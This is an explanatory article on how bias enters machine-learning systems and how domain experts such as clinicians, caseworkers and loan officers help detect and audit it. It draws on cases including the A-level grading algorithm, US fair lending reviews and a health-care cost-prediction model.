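# Domain experts in detecting, debugging and auditing bias in AI systems

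## Where bias comes from, how it is measured and who counts as a domain expert

Bias in an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a systematic and unfair difference in how the system treats people or groups. Engineers can measure many of these differences from the system's records, but they can rarely explain them from the records alone. For explanations, organisations turn to domain experts such as doctors, social workers, loan officers and recruiters, who have professional or practical knowledge of the field where the system operates. These experts do not need to know machine learning, which is the practice of fitting a model to past cases so that it can make predictions about new ones.

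When the Covid-19 pandemic prevented pupils from sitting A-levels, the British school-leaving examinations, an algorithm predicted their grades, including those of pupils in Bangladesh. The designers had assumed that pupils who do well in a mock examination will do well in the real one. But Bangladeshi schools put far more weight on the final examination and do not commonly hold mocks, so their pupils sat hastily arranged tests with little time to prepare. The algorithm also used each school's past results. Bangladeshi schools were less likely to have digital records of these, and where records were missing, the algorithm substituted an international average that was lower than the schools' actual results. The authorities eventually discarded the predictions. *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Lenders and Oloo, 2024) takes the case from a 2022 study, *The Algorithmic Imprint*. A teacher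 at one of these schools would have known about the mocks and the missing records, which a data scientist could not have learned from a table of low scores.

### Bias, disparity and unfairness

In 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum described biased computer systems as those that "systematically and unfairly discriminate" against individuals or groups. Orphanou, Otterbacher and colleagues (2021) repeat this definition at the start of their survey *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Systems*. Errors that affect everyone at random are therefore a problem of accuracy rather than bias. Hashky and Ragan (2026), in *A Systematic Review on Human Roles, Solutions, and Methodological Approaches*, also reserve the word for consistent distortions that put particular people at a disadvantage. Statisticians use "bias" for any systematic deviation of an estimate, whether or not it is unjust. The term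 is ambiguous enough that Lenders and Oloo had to drop it from their literature search.

A disparity is a measured difference between groups, in outcomes or in errors, that may or may not be unfair. In *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning*, Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues (2019) describe a well-known case from the University of California, Berkeley, where graduate programmes admitted a smaller share of women than of men. Within individual departments, women were admitted at equal or sometimes slightly higher rates than men, but they had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women each apply to one of two departments, one of which admits 60% of applicants of either sex and the other 20%. If 800 of the men but only 200 of the women choose the department with the higher admission rate, the university admits 520 men and 280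 women, although neither department treats the sexes differently.

That does not quite settle whether the result is fair. Lenders and Oloo report an argument by Hu and Kohler-Hausmann that anyone judging college admissions should also ask why women apply less often to science departments and what expectations shaped their schooling. The same dispute arises over pay. In a widely used census dataset, men earn more than women on average and also work longer hours. Mehrabi and colleagues describe a method that counts the part of the gap due to hours as "explainable", and therefore acceptable, and only the remainder as discrimination. The matching fairness criterion, conditional statistical parity, requires equal chances of a good outcome for people who share the same legitimate factors, *L*. The criterion works mathematically for any *L*, so someone has to decide whether working hours belong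 in it. That decision takes a moral judgement and knowledge of the workplace, since an employer may have offered the longer shifts mainly to men.

The absence of a disparity also does not prove fairness. When researchers tested facial analysis software, comparing men with women hid how badly it performed on dark-skinned women. They saw the problem clearly only when they divided each sex by skin type.

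### Where bias enters a system

Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, imagine two colleagues at a hospital. One builds a model to detect heart attacks and finds it misses more of them in women. She adds records of women who had heart attacks, retrains the model, and its performance for women improves. The other builds a model to rate job applicants from their CVs, using scores people gave earlier candidates, and finds it rarely rates women as suitable. He adds many more women to the data, but the model still rarely rates women as suitable.

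The framework explains the difference by writing the process as a chain of functions. A sampling function *s* picks the people who end up in the data. Two others, *r* and *t*, turn the things of interest, such as a candidate's real ability, into recorded features and labels (a label is the recorded value of what the model should predict for one case). The model *f* learns to predict labels from features, *k* scores the model, and *h* turns its predictions into decisions. Collecting data on more women changes *s*, which improved the heart-attack model because the fault was in *s*. In the hiring model the fault was in *t*, the human ratings, and every additional CV went through the same *t*. Someone who doesn't know which function is at fault can put a lot of effort into the wrong fix.

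Bias may arise before any data is collected. Even accurate data can lead to harm if the world it describes was unequal, which Suresh and Guttag call historical bias. A lender's data scientist can see that postcode predicts default and correlates with race. But the data does not show that lenders once refused to lend in whole neighbourhoods because of who lived there, a practice known as redlining. A loan officer who knows that history can judge whether a postcode is good evidence of an applicant's ability to repay.

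Designers next choose a target, the quantity that the model will predict. They usually can't directly measure what people care about, so they pick a proxy, a variable that stands in for it. Examples include a credit score for creditworthiness, a grade average for a student's success and, in one US health-care system, the cost of care for the need for care. A data scientist can measure how well a model predicts the proxy, but can't tell from the data how far the proxy differs from the real thing, because nobody recorded the real thing. An experienced admissions tutor may know which students succeed in ways that grades don't measure.

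Representation bias, which arises when the data contain too few cases from some group, is easier to check because a data scientist can count the cases. About 45% of the 1.2 million pictures in ImageNet, a collection for training image classifiers, came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. A classifier trained on it did significantly worse at recognising a bridegroom in pictures from countries such as Pakistan or India. Even a sample that matches the population can contain too few people from a small group. Pregnant people might make up 5% of adults aged 18 to 40, which gives a medical model little data to learn from. But nobody can count people who never enter the data. If a hospital has records of an infection only for patients who seemed ill enough to test, a community nurse will have a better idea than the analyst of who stayed at home.

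Measurement bias arises when a variable or label is less accurate for some group. Suresh and Guttag give the example of a company that judges its factories by the number of mistakes monitors observe. If the monitors watch one factory more closely, they will record more mistakes there, and the company may respond by watching it more closely still. A shift supervisor would know that the extra mistakes came from closer monitoring, whereas a data scientist would blame the factory. The same thing happened with COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Its data used arrests as a proxy for crime, but police patrol minority communities more heavily, so the same conduct leads to more arrests there. The resulting model wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk far more often than white ones. In medicine, the equivalent proxy is a diagnosis, which misses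 people whose illness doctors failed to detect.

Annotators also misread what they label. When researchers in Chicago analysed Twitter posts by young people involved with gangs, they hired members of the community to interpret the posts. Some phrases that would signal aggression elsewhere were lyrics by a local rapper, and certain emojis and hashtags had meanings that a general-purpose language tool missed. A data scientist can calculate how often annotators disagree, but this won't reveal the error if all the annotators are outsiders who make the same mistake.

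Fitting one model to everybody can cause aggregation bias, even when the records are sound. Levels of HbA1c, a blood measure that doctors use to diagnose and monitor diabetes, differ in complex ways between ethnic groups and between the sexes, so a single model may work badly for some patients even if every group is equally represented in the data. An analyst can detect this bias by fitting a model to each group separately and comparing the results, but a population can be divided in countless ways, and the analyst needs a clinician to say which divisions are likely to matter.

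Domain experts have less to offer on what Suresh and Guttag call learning bias, where a technical choice widens gaps in a model's performance. For example, compressing a model, or training it not to leak personal details, tends to reduce its accuracy on rare kinds of cases. Engineers can detect this loss without domain experts if the data identify the affected groups.

Evaluation can then hide earlier problems. Dark-skinned women appear in only 4.4% of the images in IJB-A, a standard test set for face recognition, so a system that failed on every one of them could still score above 95%. A data scientist can break the score down by group. Suresh and Guttag advise working with domain specialists and the people the system makes predictions or decisions about to choose which groups and kinds of error to report, because both understand the consequences of a given error.

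After deployment, developers no longer see how their system is used. Courts have used tools built to predict reoffending to help decide the length of sentences, which the tools were not designed to do. The developers' test data contain scores and outcomes but don't show how a judge reads a score at the end of a long list of cases, which a court clerk or defence lawyer sees every week.

An AI system's decisions also change the data it later learns from. Mehrabi and colleagues sort nineteen types of bias into a loop that runs from data to algorithm to user and back to data. In their search engine example, users click on the top results because they are at the top, and the engine treats the clicks as proof of quality. Pagan and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, distinguish five loops by the part of the process that a decision affects. In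 one of them, the decision changes who is in the sample. For instance, second-language speakers may stop using a voice product that recognizes their speech poorly, and so disappear from the data used to train the next version. Their complaints also stop, which can look like progress on a dashboard, and only someone in touch with the former users will know why.

### Measuring a disparity

Most fairness measures are calculated from a confusion table, which sorts people by what the system decided and by what was true. In the example below, which uses invented figures, a model selects applicants for interview, and we assume the employer knows which applicants were suitable.

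| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable, selected (true positives) | 320 | 80 |
| Suitable, rejected (false negatives) | 80 | 20 |
| Unsuitable, selected (false positives) | 120 | 80 |
| Unsuitable, rejected (true negatives) | 480 | 320 |
| All applicants | 1,000 | 500 |
| Selection rate | 44% | 32% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| Precision | 73% | 50% |
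| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 0.73 |

The selection rate is the share of all applicants whom the model selects, which for group A is 440 (320 plus 120) out of 1,000. The true positive rate is the share of suitable people whom it selects, 320 out of 400. The false positive rate is the share of unsuitable people whom it selects, 120 out of 600. Precision is the share of selected people who are suitable, 320 out of 440. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, so group B's ratio is 32% divided by 44%, or about 0.73.

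Each measure has a corresponding fairness criterion. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates, equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, equalized odds requires equal true and false positive rates, and predictive parity requires equal precision. This model meets equal opportunity and equalized odds exactly but fails the other two, because 40% of group A in the table are suitable, compared with only 20% of group B. When groups differ in this way, an imperfect model cannot satisfy every criterion at once.

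A recruiter would want to know where that 20% came from. Suppose "suitable" means that past managers gave a good rating, and that they underrated 60 capable people in group B, all of whom the model then rejected. Group B really had 160 suitable applicants, of whom the model selected 80, so the true positive rate for group B is 50% and no longer equals group A's. No calculation on the recorded data would reveal this. Real employers also seldom learn how the people they turned away would have performed.

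### Three families of mitigation

Mitigation means any change to a system's data, training, outputs or use that is meant to reduce bias. The technical methods fall into three families. Pre-processing changes the data before training, for instance by adding synthetic cases from an underrepresented group or giving more weight to existing ones. In-processing changes the training itself, often by penalising the model for unequal errors. It requires access to the model's internals and can reduce accuracy somewhat. Post-processing adjusts the model's outputs, for example by changing the score an applicant needs to pass. Of the 72 papers with algorithmic methods that Hashky and Ragan reviewed, 48 used methods that work during training, 19 before it and 11 after it, with some overlap.

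Many of these methods treat the recorded labels as correct. In the hiring example, they could equalise any row of the table without helping the 60 underrated applicants. Suresh and Guttag decline to offer a checklist that matches each bias to a remedy because, they argue, it would wrongly suggest that a complete and general set of solutions exists.

### Who counts as a domain expert

Domain expertise is knowledge of how a field works in practice: how its records are created, what its categories mean to the people who use them, and what follows from a mistake. It differs from technical skill, which lets a data scientist build a model, measure a disparity and test a repair. It also differs from legal knowledge, which lets a lawyer say where a statute is out of date and which characteristics are protected attributes, meaning those on which the law forbids or restricts discrimination. A legal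 scholar cited by Lenders and Oloo pointed out that US law from the 1970s lets borrowers see their credit records but gives them no right to see the browsing or social-media data that some lenders now use. A loan officer may be unaware of that gap but still know which kinds of applicant have no credit history, and why.

Lived experience is harder to separate from domain expertise. A benefit claimant who has been asked for documents that no longer exist knows about a problem that a caseworker may never have noticed. The Chicago researchers treated young people formerly involved with gangs as domain experts, and Hashky and Ragan also count activists who helped to design a dataset on the killing of women. The distinction is still worth keeping, because professionals and affected people can want different things from a system. In Suresh and Guttag's policing example, officers may care most about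 not missing dangerous people, while residents care about not being wrongly flagged.

Expertise does not guarantee impartiality either. Orphanou and colleagues list users, and third parties such as operators and regulators, alongside the data and the model as places where bias can enter a system. One study in their collection found that people searching Mendeley, a service for finding academic papers, disproportionately favoured authors of their own national origin. *A survey on bias in machine learning research* (2023) adds two routes to Mehrabi and colleagues' loop: data can mislead the person who reads them, as when an analyst mistakes a correlation for a cause, and that person can pass the error on to colleagues.

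### How much research gives experts a part

Research on reducing bias has so far rarely involved domain experts. Hashky and Ragan searched seven conferences on machine learning and human-computer interaction and found 833 papers from 2018 to 2024. After removing duplicates, extended abstracts and reviews, then screening the rest by title, abstract and full text, they kept 100 papers that proposed some way to reduce bias. They recorded whose work each proposal depended on. Machine-learning practitioners had a role in 97% of the papers, policymakers in 16%, data annotators in 9%, domain experts in 5% and end users in 4%. The shares overlap because one proposal may need several kinds of people. The domain experts who did take part had real influence. Medical specialists, for instance, helped develop the rules for labelling clinical images.

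The 5% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Many papers never said who would do what, so the reviewers had to infer it. The reviewers also left out journals, where much research in medicine, law and social work appears, and papers that only detect bias or audit for it, tasks in which knowledge of the field could be expected to matter most. The figure therefore describes what published mitigation methods call for, not how often hospitals or banks consult their own staff or whether consulting them helps. Only two of the 100 papers tested their solution in a real setting, so the sample offers almost no evidence on whether consultation helps. Most of the algorithmic work used public benchmark datasets, including census income data (17 papers) and COMPAS records (15), and researchers who download a benchmark don't have caseworkers at hand to consult.

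Lenders and Oloo examined a much larger set of 1,570 algorithmic fairness papers from computer science and law to see how many dealt with a particular field at all. The share rose from 12% in 2016 to 28% in 2023, and the most common fields were health, criminal justice, the courts and employment. Legal authors were much more likely than computer scientists to write about a specific field. A paper that tested a method on COMPAS data counted as dealing with criminal justice only if its abstract showed further engagement with the field, such as consulting experts or considering its laws. The labels are based only on titles and abstracts, so they will have missed some papers. Papers could also count without involving domain experts, such as recruiters for a paper about hiring.

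Still, the field-specific studies turned up problems that a general benchmark would probably have missed. In one, a hiring system's output could change depending on whether the CV was plain text or a PDF. In another, computer scientists, economists and lawyers worked with staff of the US Office of Tax Analysis on real tax records. The records did not state race, so the team had to infer it before comparing audit rates for black and other taxpayers. They then looked for affordable ways for the tax authority to narrow the gap.

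## Choosing the experts and deciding what they can change

A project team can find domain experts by asking who is available, but it then gets whatever knowledge those people happen to have. It does better to list the decisions that could make the system unfair and to ask, for each one, who understands what follows from getting it wrong. Suppose a city wants to predict which households are heading for serious debt, so that social workers can offer help early. Its list might begin like this:

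| Decision | What could go wrong | Who would know |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The model predicts missed rent, but some families pay the rent and go without heating | Debt counsellors, people who have been in debt |
| Input variables | Past contact with social services shows who asked for help, which is different from who needed it | Caseworkers |
| Groups to compare | Results by sex and ethnicity hide failures among self-employed people with irregular incomes | Debt counsellors, community organisations |
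| Balance of errors | A missed household gets no offer of help, and a wrongly flagged one gets an unwelcome visit | Social workers, affected households |
| Display of results | Staff read a high score as proof that a family is in debt | The social workers who will use it |
| Release | Nobody weighs the remaining disparity against the good the system does | The official responsible for the debt service |

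No single expert could cover this list. The last row belongs to an official because someone has to answer for the outcome.

A developer can trade false positives for false negatives by moving a threshold. This looks purely technical, and the code is the same in a fraud check as in a scheme that offers help, but the right setting can depend on what the system is for. A false positive in a fraud check accuses an innocent person, while in a scheme that offers help, a false negative may be worse because it leaves someone in need without support. Dankloff, Skoric and colleagues (2024) use this contrast in *Analysing and Organising Human Communications for AI Fairness-Related Decisions* to argue that developers need guidance from people who know the field.

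Technology companies have had particular trouble with the third row, the groups to compare. *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2019) draws on interviews with 35 people from 25 product teams and a survey of 267 practitioners. One interviewee said that teams think first of ethnicity and gender, but that for essay-marking software the important division might be between native and non-native speakers. Another, who worked on a teaching product, could get demographic figures for a whole school, but sometimes only the gifted or the remedial pupils used the product, and a teacher there could have told the team which. Among the survey respondents, 51% rated it at least "very" accurate that their teams often found serious problems only after release. The survey is several years old, and the researchers sought out teams whose products had attracted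 bad publicity, so these teams were probably more alert to unfairness than most. They still missed problems, and Holstein and colleagues suggested that teams might recruit outside experts for particular tasks.

### What researchers mean by "expert"

Once a team knows what knowledge it needs, it has to identify the people who have it, and machine-learning research offers little guidance on how. Díaz and Smith (2024), in *What Makes An Expert?*, reviewed 112 papers that described developing a system and referred to experts or non-experts in their titles. In 51 of them they found no explicit criteria for who counted as either, and in 29 they could not infer a definition from the rest of the paper. One would expect papers with these terms in their titles to define them more carefully than most. In one paper, the "experts in biology" were three graduate students and an undergraduate. Others were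 stricter, requiring board certification in dermatology or more than ten years of maintaining machines.

A claim that "experts checked the labels" therefore means little unless the team says who the experts were and why it chose them. When papers gave a reason for choosing experts, it was usually education or professional standing, which suits some decisions better than others. The Chicago researchers who hired community members to interpret Twitter posts also gave posts to graduate students in social work. The students had formal training, and community members had prepared them for the task, but they still missed details of how gang members interacted. Díaz and Smith add that nobody knows how much these differences affected the resulting model. For a language system, they suggest asking linguists about the features of a language and community groups about its cultural nuances. Either group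 could give poor advice on the other's subject, so a selection record should state which decisions each person's knowledge covers, how they acquired it and what its limits are.

In these papers, developers also use experts narrowly. Díaz and Smith counted 84 instances in which experts supplied data or explained established facts, and only 22 in which they advised on the problem or helped to design the system. Experts helped to decide what a system should predict in four instances, and they contributed to more than one phase of development in only 18 papers. Experts who label data can influence the design if the team lets them. The review describes a project on physicians' clinical notes in which the team kept revising its labels as it learned how people read the notes. This took effort, and the physicians first needed a thorough explanation of the system's purpose, but they were able to shape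 what the labels captured.

Few of the papers mentioned pay. Most of their experts came from well-paid professions, so the omission is less worrying there than in a project that also needs people affected by the system. A hospital consultant can attend a meeting on salary, while a patient may lose a day's wages. If the project pays neither, most participants will be people who can afford to come. The fee should also cover reading and preparation, or participants who aren't attending on salary will arrive knowing less about the system than those who are.

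Experts also disagree, and a project that consults only one won't discover this. Two or more should judge the same cases separately before discussing them, and the team should keep every answer, not just the majority's. The next step depends on why they disagree. If two nurses differ over what an entry in a record means, someone can find out how the ward used it. If they differ over whether a missed diagnosis is worse than a needless test, no record can settle the question, and averaging their answers only hides the choice. In that case, the person accountable for the system should decide, and record the rejected view along with the chosen one.

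### When developers fill the gap

If nobody assigns these decisions, they tend to fall to developers. Dankloff and colleagues interviewed three developers, five managers and three advisers who had worked on algorithms in the Dutch public sector, ten of them on social security and one on education. Across the transcripts, developers came up 189 times, end users such as social workers 107 times, and the people whose data the systems processed, who were nearly always citizens, only 22 times.

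Developers were the most prominent group in every task except using the finished model. They also acted as advisers in fields they had not trained in, for example when they chose which facts about a person would help to predict fraud. One developer's team defined its performance measures with the municipality, but two team members then decided between themselves which to keep. A manager without a technical background relied on technical colleagues to judge bias and error rates, and said it was a grey area when a model was good enough. Advisers often came in at the evaluation stage, just before release, or when a project had already stalled. By then the team has chosen its target and variables, and acting on an objection to either means starting again.

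Public officials often lacked the skills to question what they received. One adviser doubted that inspectors understood why the system had put certain cases on their list. The same adviser asked whether a "true positive" in a fraud check was a fraudster or someone who had not managed to fill in the forms properly. A benefits caseworker could help answer that. Contact also faded after release, and a developer said that the team did not monitor what municipalities did with the results.

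Citizens hardly took part. One interviewee recalled that citizens had rejected a municipality's model, and thought they were refusing technology in general rather than answering a specific question. But the decision whether to use a model also affects fairness, and the citizens had given their view on it. In some projects it was unclear who would make the final decision to develop or use an algorithm, or on what basis, so an objector might not have known whom to persuade.

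Eleven interviews cannot show how common these problems are. The counts are also rough, because a remark that citizens were missing from a stage counted as a mention of citizens. All the interviewees were developers, managers or advisers, so the views of caseworkers and claimants come second-hand. People who run a project also have reason to overstate how widely they consulted, so the actual consultation may have been narrower than they reported.

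Experts can also take part from the start and still have no influence. For *The Deskilling of Domain Expertise in AI Development*, Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan (2022) interviewed 68 developers building AI for low-resource settings, where specialists such as farmers and radiologists are crucial to collecting data. The developers treated these specialists as data collectors and gave them standardised, repetitive tasks. When the data was poor, the developers blamed the specialists, whom they saw as lazy, corrupt or non-compliant, and tried to discipline them. Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan call this deskilling because the projects use the specialists' labour but ignore most of what they know. They argue that domain experts should help create both datasets and models, with the same standing as technical experts.

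This habit can also conceal bias. Suppose health workers leave the age field blank for many older patients because people in the district often don't know their year of birth. A developer who blames the gaps on laziness will make the field compulsory, and the workers will enter guesses. The dataset will then look complete but be less accurate for older people. Careless work does cause some gaps, but the developer can't tell which ones without asking the people who fill in the form. Because the study's evidence comes from the developers themselves, it is strong evidence of how they saw the experts but weaker evidence of what the experts would have contributed if asked.

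### Fair lending departments in the United States

US lenders have been working out such arrangements for decades. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 forbids discrimination in mortgages and housing, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids it in every kind of credit. Lenders have long guarded against two forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment means basing a decision on a protected attribute such as race. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but leaves one group worse off without a sufficient business reason.

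In *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) call the resulting compliance programmes probably the longest-running example of algorithmic fairness in practice. They interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, outside vendors and regulators. Everyone who worked at a lender covered by the laws described a dedicated fair lending unit. The study did not set out to interview loan officers, so it is better evidence on how to organise a review than on what lending experience adds to it.

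Staff usually begin by giving each model a risk rating based on what it does, and the rating determines how thoroughly they test it. Models closer to the customer are rated as riskier, so a model that approves or prices loans gets the fullest analysis. This keeps scarce reviewers on the systems that can do the most harm, and a hospital or welfare office could do the same.

Reviewers then remove protected attributes, ask whether each remaining variable has an intuitive connection with creditworthiness, and check whether any correlates so strongly with a protected attribute that it acts as a proxy. According to a former regulator, lenders often sort the variables into three lists. Modellers may not use variables on the red list, those on the yellow list need further analysis, and those on the green list have a clear and defensible relationship to credit. The lists record a judgement about each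 variable before anyone trains a model, so the next team can consult or challenge it. However, they can miss variables that look harmless individually but reveal a protected attribute in combination.

Lenders also test the high-risk models for disparate impact, often using the impact ratio. Except in mortgage lending, they seldom know an applicant's race, so they estimate it, commonly by combining surname and address. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, had indicated that lenders could use this method, and many did. The CFPB's acceptance of the method also gave lenders a reason not to ask applicants their race.

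Lenders differ in what they count as a problem. One institution compared a model's predictions with the past default rates of black and white borrowers, and considered the model low-risk if it did not widen the gap between the two groups. That test misses historical bias. The model would still pass if earlier lenders had charged black borrowers more for the same loan and the higher payments had pushed some of them into default.

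When a model fails the test, staff look for a less discriminatory alternative, which is a model that serves the same purpose about as well with a smaller disparity. Most interviewees described a simple method called drop-one analysis. An analyst removes one variable, retrains the model, records the change in performance and disparity, then puts the variable back and removes the next. Several engineers thought this no longer worked for complex models, where the remaining variables can often make up for the missing one. A few lenders instead built many candidate models with different designs, sometimes thousands, and chose the fairest of those that performed within 1% or 2% of the best.

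### The wall between modellers and testers

Many lenders keep the people who build models apart from those who test them for discrimination, and only the testers may see data on race or sex. The lenders fear that a modeller who knew applicants' race might use it, which would be disparate treatment. Some also withhold the details of the test results, so a modeller learns that the model has failed but not how. One engineer described a long exchange in which modellers tried to repair a model without seeing the analysis. Another left a job partly because the testers were so reluctant to talk to the modellers.

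Black and colleagues think lenders read the law too cautiously and many newer methods for reducing bias would survive a thorough legal review. Some lenders have begun to loosen the separation. In one arrangement, the modelling team finishes the best model it can, formally closes that stage, and only then tests for disparities. Another lender gives modellers a tool that estimates the disparity without showing anyone's race. The lender limits how often they can run it, because someone who ran it 150 times could use the results to work around the ban on demographic data.

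Withholding error rates and individual cases from domain experts would defeat much of the purpose of consulting them. A loan officer who hears only that a model "failed for group B" cannot suggest why. If the officer could also see each group's error rates and some of the rejected applications, with names removed, they might notice that many applicants had seasonal jobs and that the model treated their winter income as permanent.

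### Who had the last word, and why lenders did the work

Fair lending staff advise executives, who make the decision. An executive may reject a fairer model because it costs too much, provided the business accepts the legal risk. One lawyer doubted that the rules obliged a lender to lose money to narrow a gap. One argument for this arrangement is that executives answer for the whole business, while reviewers don't bear the cost of a bad loan. But it also lets the people who want to keep a model decide how good its replacement must be.

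Much of the conflict was over small losses in performance. One common score measures how well a model separates people who default from people who repay. According to one vendor, some modellers with a score of 0.5 would reject an alternative that scored 0.49. The same vendor pointed out that lenders let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or even 5% over time before they retrain it, and asked why they would accept that loss from neglect but not to reduce a disparity. It is a good argument, and an organisation can settle the matter by setting one tolerance for both kinds of loss before anybody sees the results.

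Lenders did all this mainly because examiners came to check. Enforcement of US employment law depends almost entirely on people complaining of discrimination, but financial regulators can inspect lenders routinely, without suspecting a problem, and order them to correct weaknesses. Lenders' staff told Black and colleagues that they worried more about these examinations than about lawsuits. Without the legal risk, one lawyer said, "we wouldn't even do this review." Fair lending teams also used news of settlements at other companies to argue for higher standards at their own.

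Lenders also rarely did more than examiners expected. One engineer's firm tested mostly for race and sex because regulators seemed content with that, although the law protects other characteristics. Regulators never set a clear standard for how much disparity or loss of performance was acceptable. Some teams used this freedom to try better methods, while others did the minimum. One lender often skipped statistical tests for conventional models built on ordinary credit data because its staff were confident they could justify those models. When a lender wanted to launch a model despite a disparity, it often prepared a memo for the regulator listing the variables, the test results, any fairer models it had found and its reasons for not using them. Such a memo can record an honest search for fairer models or merely justify a decision that executives had already made.

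Black and colleagues approached more than 100 people to recruit 35 participants, interviewed nobody from smaller lenders or state regulators, and relied on what participants chose to reveal about sensitive work. The interviews are good evidence that examinations led to teams, tests and records, but the study did not measure whether disparities shrank, so it can't show how many borrowers got fairer treatment as a result.

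### Where the US rules stand

The federal government has since removed much of this pressure. An executive order in April 2025 told agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability, and three banking regulators changed their rules or guidance between July and September, according to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee. One was the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. Its examiners still look for disparate treatment but no longer request or review a bank's own analysis of disparate impact (OCC, 2025).

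The CFPB went further and issued a rule in April 2026 that removed disparate impact from the regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and declared that the Act does not recognise it. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the rule took effect on 21 July 2026. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations had sued in Washington in May but did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime. The two sides will exchange written arguments until 12 January 2027. The National Urban League and an association of community development groups filed a second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026, according to a statement from one of the organisations representing them (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

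The rule does not settle whether the Act itself covers disparate impact. Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently found that it does, but Consumer Finance Monitor expects the question to reach the Supreme Court and thinks the conservative majority may well disagree. Lenders can also still be liable for disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, so Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026) advises them not to abandon disparate impact analysis.

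Mortgage lenders therefore still have a federal reason to test for disparate impact. For credit cards and car loans, the pressure now comes mainly from the states and from the chance that a court will overturn the rule. Black and colleagues finished their interviews before the CFPB issued the rule, so their study can't show how many lenders have kept their tests. If their interviewees were right about why lenders test, some will have cut back. An organisation that wants its reviewers to outlast a change of government needs to give them powers that don't depend on government rules.

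### What to settle in writing

Before work starts, the team and its experts should agree on when the experts join, what they may see, whether they can stop a release, and who must respond to them.

The team should use the list of decisions to set each expert's starting date. Experts whose knowledge bears on the target have to join before the team chooses it, while someone who understands how staff will read a score can join later. The agreement should also include at least one meeting after release to compare what the team expected with what users do.

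Experts should get enough information to explain a problem as well as hear about it. That normally means plain definitions of the variables, error rates for each group and a sample of cases the system got wrong, with names removed. If legal or privacy restrictions rule out some of this, the agreement should specify what the experts will get instead. Someone also has to explain the figures, because domain experts can misread fairness measures.

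Whether experts should be able to block a release is harder to decide. Experts who can only advise can be ignored, as the fair lending teams found, but a veto lets one person stop a useful system, perhaps to protect a professional interest. A reasonable compromise is to let an expert's written objection hold the release until a named senior person accepts it or overrules it with signed reasons. That person should not be the manager whose deadline depends on the release.

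In the city's debt project, the agreement might say that two debt counsellors and two people who have been in debt will join before the city chooses a target, and that all four will be paid the same hourly fee. They will see results by group and 50 anonymous cases of each kind of error. Any two of them can delay the release for up to 20 working days. The head of the debt service must answer every objection in writing within that time, and the city may release the system only after she has done so.

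A reviewer of a finished project can use the same points to check whether the experts' involvement was nominal. It is a bad sign if the experts only labeled data, if they first met the team after it had chosen the target, or if the project describes them only as "experts". Other bad signs are a file that explains at length why the chosen model is acceptable but lists no alternatives, and a rule that a fairer model must match the original's performance exactly. Minutes that record presentations to the experts but no questions from them suggest that the experts only listened.

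The most useful thing to ask for is one decision that changed because of an expert, with the versions before and after. A sound project may occasionally have no such example because the experts agreed with the team's proposals. In that case, the file should still contain the questions the experts asked, the material they saw and the answers they received.

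## Checking what the system predicts and the data it learns from

Experts who join a project early should check the target first, because every later test on the same data relies on the recorded target being correct.

### Reviewing the target

A review of the target has three steps:

1. State the real goal in the words of someone who works in the field, without mentioning data. A hospital, for example, may want to find the patients who would benefit most from a nurse's regular attention.
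2. State exactly what the system will predict, who records it and why. In the hospital's case this might be the total cost of a patient's care over the next year, which billing staff record so that the hospital gets paid.
3. Ask for whom the two come apart. Some patients need a nurse but cost little, perhaps because they rarely see a doctor. Others cost a lot but don't need a nurse, such as a healthy person who has had one expensive operation.

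Engineers can do most of the first two steps themselves, but it takes someone who knows how the records are made to say for which people the record is a poor measure of the goal. Experts usually find it easier to talk about particular people than about the validity of a proxy, so a team might ask a nurse to think of a patient she worried about last year whose bills were low, and to explain why. If she says that patients without a car skip appointments, an analyst can look for a measure of illness that doesn't depend on appointments and compare it with cost for patients who live far away.

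Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, want auditors to demand a written review of what a system predicts. They argue that an audit should record which proxies the system uses, why those proxies represent the real goal, who chose the objective, and what alternatives those people considered. Otherwise, an audit that starts after an organisation has fixed its objective may certify a system that accurately predicts the wrong thing.

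### A model that predicted cost instead of illness

US hospitals and insurers use commercial risk scores to choose patients for care management programmes, which offer extra nursing help and appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used algorithm's scores for 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients at or above the 97th percentile of risk and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year.

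The algorithm was calibrated for cost, meaning that Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost roughly the same amount. At the median score, for example, Black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. An auditor who checked the scores only against cost, the recorded target, would have found almost nothing wrong.

The researchers then linked the scores to medical records and compared the health of black and white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and anaemia, and worse kidney function. These laboratory results and vital signs measure illness directly, regardless of what the hospital billed.

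The explanation was that black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. An accurate prediction of cost would therefore understate black patients' need for care. Their costs were lower for inpatient surgery and specialists, but higher for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues pointed to other likely barriers, such as transport, work, childcare, mistrust of doctors and discrimination by doctors.

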